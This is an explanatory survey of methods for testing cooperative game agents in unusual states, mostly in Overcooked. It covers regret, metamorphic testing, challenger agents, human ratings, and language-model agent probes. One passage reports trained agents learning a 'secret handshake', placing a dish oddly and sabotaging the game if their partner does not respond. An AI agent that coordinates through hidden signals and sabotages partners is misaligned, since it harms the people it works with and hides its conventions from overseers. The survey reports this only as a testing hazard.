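*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) compares how pairs of players work together by swapping their members. If the new pairs score as well as the originals, the differences between the original pairs probably don't matter to the task. For example, two chefs may take different routes to the same pot without affecting their partners. A designer could try each candidate response with partners from several trained pairs. A response that works with all of them belongs on the list of acceptable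 responses. If it works only with partners who expect it, the test has to specify the partner.

### A bug is a state where another policy does better

*Debugging a Policy*, by Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), needs no list of responses. It defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better than the agent. If *V*^π(*s*) is the result the agent's policy achieves from state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the best result any policy could achieve, then *s* is a bug when:

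| *V*^π(*s*) − *V*\*(*s*) | > 0

This difference is the regret that MADRID estimates in football. Steinmetz and colleagues used planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks, and measured either the cost of the agent's plan or whether the agent reached the goal.

The definition covers everything the agent does after the starting state, because a series of harmless actions can add up to a failure. In one example, the agent can reach the goal directly from either of two neighbouring states but keeps moving back and forth between them. Each move could be the start of a successful plan, so an oracle that checked moves one at a time would miss the failure. The Overcooked agents that kept picking up and putting down the same onion had a similar problem.

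The definition also excludes failures that no policy could have avoided, which can be very common. In Matching Blocksworld, where a wrong move can make the puzzle impossible, the agents failed from many of the test states, but on average only 1.1 per cent of the states they failed from were solvable. In Floortile, another puzzle with dead ends, the figure was 4.6 per cent, so counting every failure as a bug would have been wrong more than 95 per cent of the time.

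Confirming a bug is difficult because finding the best possible result can be as hard as solving the whole planning problem. Planning researchers have many heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Some are optimistic and never overestimate that distance, while pessimistic estimates never underestimate it, usually because they come from a plan that a program has already found.

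Suppose an agent takes 40 timesteps to deliver a soup, and an optimistic estimate shows that no agent could do it in fewer than 18. This doesn't confirm a bug, because the best possible time might still be 40. If a planner then finds a way to do it in 28, the state is a bug, and the agent wastes between 12 and 22 timesteps. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that optimistic and pessimistic estimates can confirm a bug only by showing that a better plan exists. Comparing the state with a second one doesn't help. Optimistic estimates can still rule out a bug by showing that no agent could succeed from the state or that the agent's plan is already the best.

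Steinmetz and colleagues tried four ways of confirming bugs:

- An existing program called Aras takes the agent's plan and tries to improve it.
- A lookahead search tries every sequence of up to two actions, then lets the agent carry on from there. If the agent does better after one of these detours, the original state is a bug.
- In puzzles where the agent can always undo its actions, every state is solvable, so every failure is a bug.
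- In the same puzzles, the agent can also go back to an earlier state and start again. If going back takes 3 steps and the agent needs 20 from there, a plan of 23 steps exists. An agent that takes 40 steps wastes at least 17.

In the six puzzles with reversible actions where agents failed, lookahead confirmed that between 20 and 98 per cent of the failures were bugs. Neither lookahead nor Aras was consistently better at finding plans that reached the goal at too high a cost. In Blocksworld, lookahead found faults in 49 per cent of the agent's successful plans and Aras in 20 per cent. In Matching Blocksworld, lookahead found faults in 8 per cent and Aras in 60 per cent. Going back to an earlier state rarely helped.

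Chefs in Overcooked can't take an onion out of the pot, so the two methods that rely on undoing actions don't work there. Lookahead could work with a simulated partner whose random choices the tester can repeat. With six actions, the tester would have 36 two-step detours to try, one of which might free an agent stuck in a loop. A human partner would be a problem because the method assumes the tester knows exactly what each action will lead to, as Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*.

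### Failing in an easier version of the same state

If an agent can deliver soup in a crowded kitchen, it should also be able to deliver it in a less crowded one. Metamorphic testing uses such relations between inputs to find faults, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to agents. If an agent succeeds from one state but fails from an easier version of it, the failure counts as a bug.

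They define "easier" precisely. State *t* is easier than state *s* if, for every policy that plays from *s*, there is a policy that succeeds from *t* whenever the first succeeds from *s*, given the same random events. (The definition also allows *t* to be equally hard.) Let *P*(π, *s*) be the probability that the agent's policy fails from *s*, and *P*\*(*s*) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often from *t* than from *s*, then:

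*P*(π, *t*) > *P*(π, *s*) ≥ *P*\*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*t*)

The agent therefore fails from *t* more often than it needs to, and the tester never has to work out the best policy.

Eniser and colleagues tested agents in three single-player games. They made a state easier by removing a car from a motorway, lowering the ground under a landing spacecraft, or smoothing the terrain for a walking robot. For each test state, their program generated up to 500 slightly harder versions and checked whether the agent did better in any of them. The changes had to be small because an agent is unlikely to succeed in a much harder state but fail in the easier one.

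In the motorway game, where the correct verdict could be worked out for every state, the method found an average of 553 bugs, compared with 589 for a perfect oracle. It also avoids counting failures the agent could not prevent. At least half of the spacecraft's crashes in the test states were unavoidable, and an oracle that treated every crash as a bug would have counted them.

In a kitchen, it is harder to be sure that a change makes the task easier. Suppose the agent and its partner deliver a soup in 45 timesteps with dishes on four counters. The tester removes one dish, and the agent now stands still. This may be a bug, but the change may also have made the task harder. The team may have used that dish the first time, and fetching another may take too long. The partner may also react to the change, perhaps by walking to the dish dispenser and blocking the agent, whereas the other cars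 in the motorway game keep to their lanes and speeds whatever the agent does.

To check, the tester can take the agent's actions from the successful run and replay them in the tidier kitchen with the same partner. If the replay delivers a soup in time, the agent's failure there was avoidable. If it doesn't, a planner can look for another solution. In a game without chance events, any solution is enough, because once the agent has succeeded from the first state, the definition counts the second as easier if it can be solved at all.

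Sometimes a change that looks like progress makes the task impossible. If the pot in the onion jam held only two onions, one chef could add a third and free a hand for a dish. A tester who put the third onion in the pot directly would recreate the jam.

Other changes are certain to make the task easier but can't reveal a bug because they don't affect anything the agent observes. For example, a test might raise the time limit for delivering a soup from 60 timesteps to 80. An agent that can't see the clock will act the same way under both limits, and any run that delivers a soup within 60 timesteps also delivers one within 80, so the agent can't succeed with the shorter limit and fail with the longer one.

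Testers currently have to design these changes by hand for each game. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to derive them automatically for planning problems with fully specified rules, but a human partner's behaviour is not fully specified.

### Training a challenger

Differential testing compares two programs that do the same job and investigates where their results differ. *Learning from the Test*, by He, Shi and colleagues (2026), presents Delta, which trains a second agent for this purpose. Delta works in two stages:

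1. A fuzzer runs the agent from many starting states for two hours, looking for crashes and other serious failures. Delta records every run, including the successful ones.
2. Delta trains a challenger on these recordings alone, without letting it play. It then runs both agents from new starting states and flags each state where the challenger earns more reward.

The second search favours states that are unfamiliar, that show a large advantage for the challenger, or where the two agents behave differently. The rule for flagging a state is:

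*R*(challenger) > *R*(agent) + *δ*

Here *R* is the total reward from one run, and *δ* is the smallest advantage that counts. He and colleagues set *δ* to 0. They tested agents in five simulated control tasks, each with one player. The challenger in the table comes from the most successful of three training methods, which keeps the challenger's actions close to those in the recordings:

| Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | States flagged | Distinct regions |
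|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 81 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 58 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 467 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,508 |

Delta flagged an average of 2,518 states per task, on average 50.2 per cent more than the best of three other search programs. All four used the same challenger, so the increase comes from Delta's way of searching. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the challenger was slightly worse than the agent on average but still did better from thousands of starting states. Weaker teams exposed faults in TiZero in much the same way.

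The bug counts include very small differences. In Acrobot, the agent loses 1 point per timestep, so a challenger that finishes one timestep sooner exposes a "bug". In Overcooked, a one-timestep difference could decide whether the last soup counts, and raising *δ* to 10 wouldn't exclude it, because that soup is worth 20 points. A tester could instead compare how long each agent takes to make its next delivery.

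He and colleagues also retrained the original agents on runs in which the challenger had done better. Average reward rose in all five tasks, and a new search found fewer serious failures. The number fell from 1,184 to 265 in Acrobot, but only from 154 to 106 in Hopper. The flagged states seem to have been useful for training, but the researchers compared the retrained agents only with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

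If the challenger never wins, He and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent is close to the best possible. This evidence is weak because the challenger learned everything from the agent's own games. If the agent never tried moving a dish out of the way, the challenger has no recording of what happens next, and both may fail in the same states.

When a game involves chance, an agent may do better in a single run by luck. He and colleagues added random gusts of wind to Hopper, ran each agent five times from every state, and flagged a state only if the challenger's rewards were significantly higher than the tested agent's at the 5 per cent level. The average number of flagged states fell from 1,739 to 88, partly because each state now took ten runs to test, so fewer states could be tested in the two hours. This rule can still flag nearly one state in 20 when the agents are equally good.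 Among 1,000 such states, it could report almost 50 false bugs, so a tester should rerun the flagged states.

### Asking people

People can recognize a sensible response even if nobody thought to list it beforehand. Researchers usually ask players for their opinions in a questionnaire after a game. Sarkar and colleagues asked Overcooked players how far they agreed that the AI had always acted reasonably. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) asked players to rate, on a five-point scale, whether their partner had contributed to the deliveries and responded to their attempts to work together. Zhang and colleagues also asked players to rate how much each agent frustrated them and got in their way, and the new agent scored lower than the others on both.

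These answers describe a whole game. If an unusual state lasts for 10 timesteps out of 200, a player may forget it or let it affect their opinion of the whole game. Players can also misjudge how much an agent contributed. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, players rated an agent trained with a maximum-entropy population slightly above the researchers' own agent, COLE. The first agent always went round the kitchen anticlockwise, so players could plan around it, and the researchers think this predictability misled players about its contribution and teamwork. When players compared two agents directly, they preferred COLE, with scores above 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

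Researchers can use players' comments to decide which behaviours to count as failures. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 32 people move objects through narrow spaces with two AI partners. The players complained that one partner held on to objects instead of passing them, didn't come to help with heavy ones, and couldn't grasp large ones. The researchers then counted these failures in the games. The rate of failed handovers was 80 per cent for that partner and 34 per cent for the other. A tester could turn each complaint into a pass condition.

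For one unusual state, the tester does better to ask people about that state directly. The tester can show them the kitchen, give them time to think, and ask what they would do before they see the agent's choice. Suppose five out of ten people would fetch an onion, four would fetch a dish and one would wait. The tester would accept the first two responses and ask the tenth person why they would wait. Ten answers may not be enough to find every reasonable response. If one person in five would choose a particular response, there is about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten will choose it.

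Experts can also examine the reasoning behind an agent's choices. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) gave AI researchers a checklist-based method for testing an agent that plans its moves in a real-time strategy game. The researchers found previously unknown flaws in the agent's reasoning. The method requires an agent with plans that people can inspect, and most Overcooked agents don't have such plans.

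Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. *CollabBench* (2026) uses one to assess an Overcooked assistant, giving it the player's profile, the conversation so far and the available actions. Among other things, the model must judge whether an action was really helpful or only helped by chance. A tester would still need people to rate some of the same moments to check whether the model's ratings match theirs.

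### Three verdicts on one state

The choice of oracle can change a test's result. In this invented example, two chefs walk round a central counter. The pot holds two onions, both chefs are empty-handed, and 100 timesteps remain. The tester runs each of two agents 20 times from this state with the same partner.

Agent A promptly fetches an onion or a dish in almost every run. Agent B usually stands still for the first 30 timesteps, then works quickly. Both average 40 points, while a reference policy averages 60 with the same partner.

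| Test oracle | Pass condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward threshold | More than 20 points on average | 40: pass | 40: pass |
| Comparison with a reference policy | No more than 10 points below the reference | 20 below: fail | 20 below: fail |
| Human-written condition | Has added an onion or is holding a dish by timestep 20, in at least 18 of 20 runs | 19 runs: pass | 3 runs: fail |

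The fixed threshold catches only very bad results, so it may miss Agent B's pause if the partner did enough work to compensate. The human-written condition detects the pause but doesn't cover the remaining 80 timesteps, in which Agent A could be doing something wasteful. The comparison shows that a higher score is possible with this partner, but the tester would have to watch the runs to find out why either agent fell short.

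A tester with only the comparison would treat the two agents as equally faulty. Agent B clearly has a problem at the start. Agent A might have one too, but the reference policy may simply be adapted to this partner.

### When the reference policy shares the partner's habits

Jha and colleagues show two agents from separate runs of self-play in Counter Circuit. One learned to move clockwise around the counter and the other anticlockwise. Each works very well with a partner that circles in the same direction, but the two struggle together. If the clockwise agent were the partner in a test, a clockwise reference policy would have an advantage that had nothing to do with the starting state.

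To check for this, the tester can repeat the comparison with an anticlockwise partner. These are possible results for Agent A:

| Player | Score with clockwise partner | Score with anticlockwise partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise reference | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Anticlockwise reference | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Agent A | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the tester uses the better reference for each partner, Agent A has a regret of 20 points both times. Yet neither reference has a higher average than Agent A. The comparison treats the references as one player who knows which way the partner will go before the run begins, which Agent A has no way of knowing. If *J*ₛ(π, *p*) is the average score of policy π with partner *p* from state *s*, then in general:

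average over *p* of [ max over π of *J*ₛ(π, *p*) ] ≥ max over π of [ average over *p* of *J*ₛ(π, *p*) ]

Here the left side is 60 and the right side is 40, if the two references are the only policies considered. The 20-point difference is the value of knowing the partner in advance. The games that Steinmetz, Eniser and He and their colleagues used have no partner, so this question doesn't arise.

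Partners can share habits far more specific than a direction of travel. To produce a varied set of partners, Sarkar and colleagues considered training agents to score badly with partners who followed other conventions. Such agents can learn a secret handshake. In one example, a chef puts a dish in a strange place and sabotages the game if the other chef doesn't pick it up. A reference policy that had trained with this partner would pick up the dish and score well. An agent that sensibly carried on fetching onions would score nothing, so its regret would be very large.

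Sarkar and colleagues discourage handshakes by changing how games begin in training. Some games start with a mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar pairings, then switch without warning to ordinary play in which both chefs earn points for soup. A handshake is then no longer a reliable sign that sabotage will be rewarded. Testers who use trained agents as partners should check for similar behaviour, because the stray dish would look like an ordinary edge-case state.

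A fairer reference is a single policy that has to play with every partner in the test without having trained with any of them. Such a policy is possible, since an agent that Jha and colleagues trained across many kitchens could work with both the clockwise and the anticlockwise agent. If a reference like this averaged 55 points with each partner, Agent A's 40 would be a real weakness. Agent A might be slow to notice which way its partner is going, or it might handle the state badly whoever the partner is. To find out which, the tester can use a partner that stays out of the way while Agent A and the reference each make the soup alone. If Agent A still scores lower, the partner's habits can't explain the gap.

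## How are edge-case states tested in agents built on language models?

A language model can play Overcooked without practising first. At each decision, a program describes the kitchen in words, the model outputs a job such as picking up an onion, and a second program turns the job into steps. The model doesn't have to plan a route around a counter, so it avoids some of the failures seen in trained policies. However, the second program can make mistakes that look like the model's.

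A tester can create an unusual state by changing a sentence in the description given to the model. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tidy kitchen with the phrase "counters have nothing", which a tester could replace with a list of dishes. This is enough to ask the model once what to do next. To continue playing from that state, the tester must also change the game itself, or the agent may try to pick up a dish that exists only in the text.

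Asking the agent questions can also show whether it misread the state or planned badly. Agashe and colleagues asked three questions about each edge case, covering the surroundings, the partner's needs and the best next action. The models did best on the surroundings and worst on the next action, where some did worse than guessing.

With a trained policy, testers can count how often a state came up in its training games. A general-purpose language model has no such record, so nobody can say whether a state such as a crowded counter is out of distribution for it. Testers can only count which states come up when the agent plays from normal starts.

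### Scoring requests for help

Sun and colleagues divided the kitchen so that neither agent can cook alone. Alice, the assistant, has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob, the chef, has the pot, the oven, the serving area and the only copy of the recipe. They pass things across a shared counter, and Bob has to request each of Alice's actions. The 30 recipes fall into six levels, which require between 2 and 17 collaborative actions. The pair fails if it takes more than 1.5 times the shortest possible time.

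The researchers also score the process. They wrote out the most efficient sequences of actions for each recipe and compare each agent's actions with them:

score = (1 + *β*²)*D* / (*m* + *β*²*n*)

Here *m* is the number of actions in the reference sequence, *n* is the number the agent has taken, and *D* is how many reference actions it has completed in order, counting from the first. The setting *β*, which is 0.95, controls the penalty for extra actions.

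Alice's sequence for baked pumpkin soup has seven actions. After three correct actions, the score is 0.59. A correct fourth action raises it to 0.72, while fetching an egg lowers it to 0.54. Bob's request counts as correct if the requested actions would raise the score, and Alice's response counts as correct if her planned actions would raise it. The tester can see whether the request or the response was wrong.

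This score can be misleading in an edge-case state. The reference sequences start from a tidy kitchen, so the formula counts clearing a counter as a wasted action even when it is necessary. The tester has to write a new reference sequence that starts from the unusual state.

These are some of the 2025 success rates, in per cent, from 50 games per level:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
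|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten people playing in pairs did almost perfectly at every level. Most of the larger models were better at answering requests than at making them. In one game, Bob asked Alice to cut an aubergine but didn't ask her to put it on the chopping board first. Alice copied the request exactly, so the cut was impossible. In another game, Bob left out the same step for a pumpkin and Alice added it.

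### The same kitchen in different words

Sun and colleagues used something close to a unit test to find out when requests go wrong. They picked saved moments from level 3 games when a particular request was due, five for each of five successive actions, and ran each one 20 times. All four models tested did well on the first action and worse on later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B increasingly requested actions that Alice had already taken or that the recipe didn't need yet.

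The researchers then rewrote the recipe, splitting steps such as "Cut a pumpkin into slices" into separate actions. The models did better, but their performance still declined over the sequence. When the researchers moved the required action to the top of the recipe, the decline largely disappeared. They suggest that models give more weight to text that comes early and have trouble following long sequences. But a model that always requested the first line would also have improved, so the result isn't evidence of a better understanding of the kitchen.

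An agent that fails when a state is described one way may be failing because of the description, so the failure is weak evidence that the state itself is the problem. The tester can describe the same state in several ways, for instance with the counters listed first or last, and check whether the agent fails each time.

The 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on the six difficulty levels. Success rates were so close to the maximum that the researchers counted dishes per 50-step game instead. With a standard prompt, pairs averaged 4.9 dishes at level 1 and 1.1 at level 6. But both chefs could use the whole kitchen and read the recipe, and they couldn't send messages, so these games don't show whether the newer model is better at asking for help.

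Yuan and colleagues also found that copies of one model often chose the same station, leaving nobody to prepare the ingredients. This complicates the check in which two copies of an agent play from a troublesome state, since copies of a language model may get stuck just because they reason alike.

### ProbeAgent: testing the explanation of a failure

A developer who watches an agent fail can usually think of a reason. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, test such reasons automatically. Their tests, called probes, each have four parts: an environment in which actions have effects, an instruction, an automatic checker and a reference solution. The procedure works as follows:

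1. A language model builds a probe from a benchmark task that the agent has failed.
2. The program runs the reference solution, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail. A separate model session looks for shortcuts, missing rules and leaked answers.
3. The agent attempts the probe. If it fails, a model writes an explanation with four parts: the mistake, when it happened, the condition that triggered it and the action that would have corrected it.
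4. A model builds sibling tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. These go through the same checks.
5. The agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a model judges whether it made the same mistake.

Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the required report. The suspected trigger is the need to deliver a file after a calculation. A sibling task might require the agent to query a database and save the answer in a different format. The mistake has recurred if the agent stops without trying to save the answer, but a wrong answer or a failed attempt to save is a different mistake.

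Huang and colleagues call a mistake agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, and task-specific if it recurs in none. Both verdicts require at least three siblings. They tested 22 combinations of models and supporting software, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and collected 1,244 failures. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached sibling testing:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
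| Recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in none | 48 |
| Too few siblings for a verdict | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half (48) never recurred and only 21 per cent recurred widely. An explanation that fits one failure is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do elsewhere. Some of the explanations that never recurred may still describe real but occasional mistakes, because an agent that makes a mistake in one run out of five has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding it in all nine runs (0.8⁹).

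Recurrence doesn't prove that the trigger causes the failure either, because every sibling contains it. An agent that often leaves files unsaved for some other reason would also fail the siblings. The tester can check this by adding matching tasks without the trigger.

Huang and colleagues also group failures by cause. They found 163 groups among 264 failures that a simpler scheme had labelled "incomplete". Two people checked a sample of the descriptions written for such groups. On average, they accepted 90 per cent of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83 per cent of similar but incorrect ones.

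Building valid probes was difficult. Over 1,451 rounds of construction, 349 candidates failed checks that ran the reference solution and the idle agent. The reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. The researchers inspected 20 accepted environments by hand and found that six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

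None of the environments is a collaborative game. The original tasks include coding, spreadsheets, legal questions and customer service. A customer in a service task is the closest thing to a partner, but doesn't share the work as a second chef does.

### A kitchen full of dishes as a probe

The test with dishes on four of five counters can be the basis for a probe. In this invented version, the fifth counter has a dish on it too:

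| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | There is a dish on every counter and the pot holds two onions. The agent is empty-handed at the front right. The partner holds a dish and will deliver the soup when it is ready. |
| Instruction | The rules, the available actions and the goal of delivering soup, followed by a description that the game generates from the state |
| Checker | A program that reads the game state and gives a pass if the third onion is in the pot by timestep 20 |
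| Reference solution | Pick up an onion and put it in the pot |

The tester could base the instruction on *CollabBench*, which lists suitable actions such as "pickup(onion)" and "put_onion_in_pot()". The tester should leave out its advice against picking up a dish before the soup is ready, because that tells the agent how to deal with the clutter.

An agent that does nothing fails, as it should, because its partner is holding a dish with nowhere to put it and so can't fetch the onion. The reference solution passes in six timesteps, which proves that an agent can meet the pass condition from this state, with this partner and within the time limit.

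To prove that the state is solvable, the reference solution has to continue until a soup is delivered. The agent fetches another onion, which takes the agent out of the partner's way, and the partner collects and delivers the soup.

If the agent also started with a dish in its hands, dishes would jam the kitchen as onions did in the earlier example. No reference solution would exist, so the tester would have to discard the probe.

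A probe can be unfair even when its reference solution works, because the solution's author may know a rule that the instruction leaves out. An agent that doesn't know a counter holds only one object might waste time trying to put a second one on it. Huang and colleagues' reviewer found a necessary rule missing in 220 rounds of construction. They also reran the reference solutions in nine environments where every agent had failed, and all nine passed. The reruns showed that those tasks were possible, but not whether the instructions were adequate.

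Suppose an agent keeps trying to put dishes away, and the suspected trigger is the lack of a free surface. Sibling probes could keep that trigger but use onions instead of dishes, a different kitchen, or a warehouse with full shelves. The same kitchen with clear counters would be the matching task without the trigger. The tester also has to decide what happens after an impossible action. Collab-Overcooked sends the agent an error message and lets it try again, but the message may reveal what the agent had overlooked.

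### Changing the state during a game

You, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SyncPlan*, changed the state while agents built on language models were playing Overcooked. A chef might drop an onion on the floor, the pot might lose some of its contents, or a chef might suddenly move to a distant counter. Every method faced the same sequence of events. The researchers ran one kitchen both with and without these events, and measured how often the pair completed the task:

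| Method | Usual game | Game with events |
|---|---|---|
| SyncPlan | 96% | 93% |
| DPT-Agent (language model) | 91% | 72% |
| ProAgent (language model) | 88% | 65% |
| PBT (reinforcement learning) | 92% | 89% |
| Greedy (rule-based) | 41% | 59% |

The five rival methods based on language models lost between 13 and 24 percentage points. You et al. don't name the model these methods used in these games, so the losses may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

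SyncPlan uses one language model to plan for both chefs, so it isn't a teammate. A small network detects changes that make the plan out of date and triggers a new one. That network was trained on examples of the same three kinds of event used in the test, so SyncPlan's small loss in performance doesn't show how it would handle other kinds.

The greedy program did better with the events than without them. Moving a chef may sometimes free a stuck pair, so the events could help as well as harm. The events also create different states from those a clumsy partner would produce, because the usual rules don't let players drop an onion on the floor or take one out of the pot.

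Other 2026 studies alter tasks for language-model agents that work alone. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) changes ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one aspect at a time. One version adds objects that resemble the one the agent needs. Each version uses the same 274 tasks as the original, so a tester can trace a drop in score to the change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) also pairs original tasks with altered ones, but for agents that work through a computer terminal. It keeps the altered tasks solvable and doesn't tell the agent what has changed.

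*AgentPerturb* (2026) sometimes removes information the agent needs and then requires the agent to ask for it. The same rule would suit a kitchen where the agents can talk. If the description leaves out what the partner is holding, asking may be the most sensible response, but a checker that looks only for an onion in the pot would give the agent no credit for asking.
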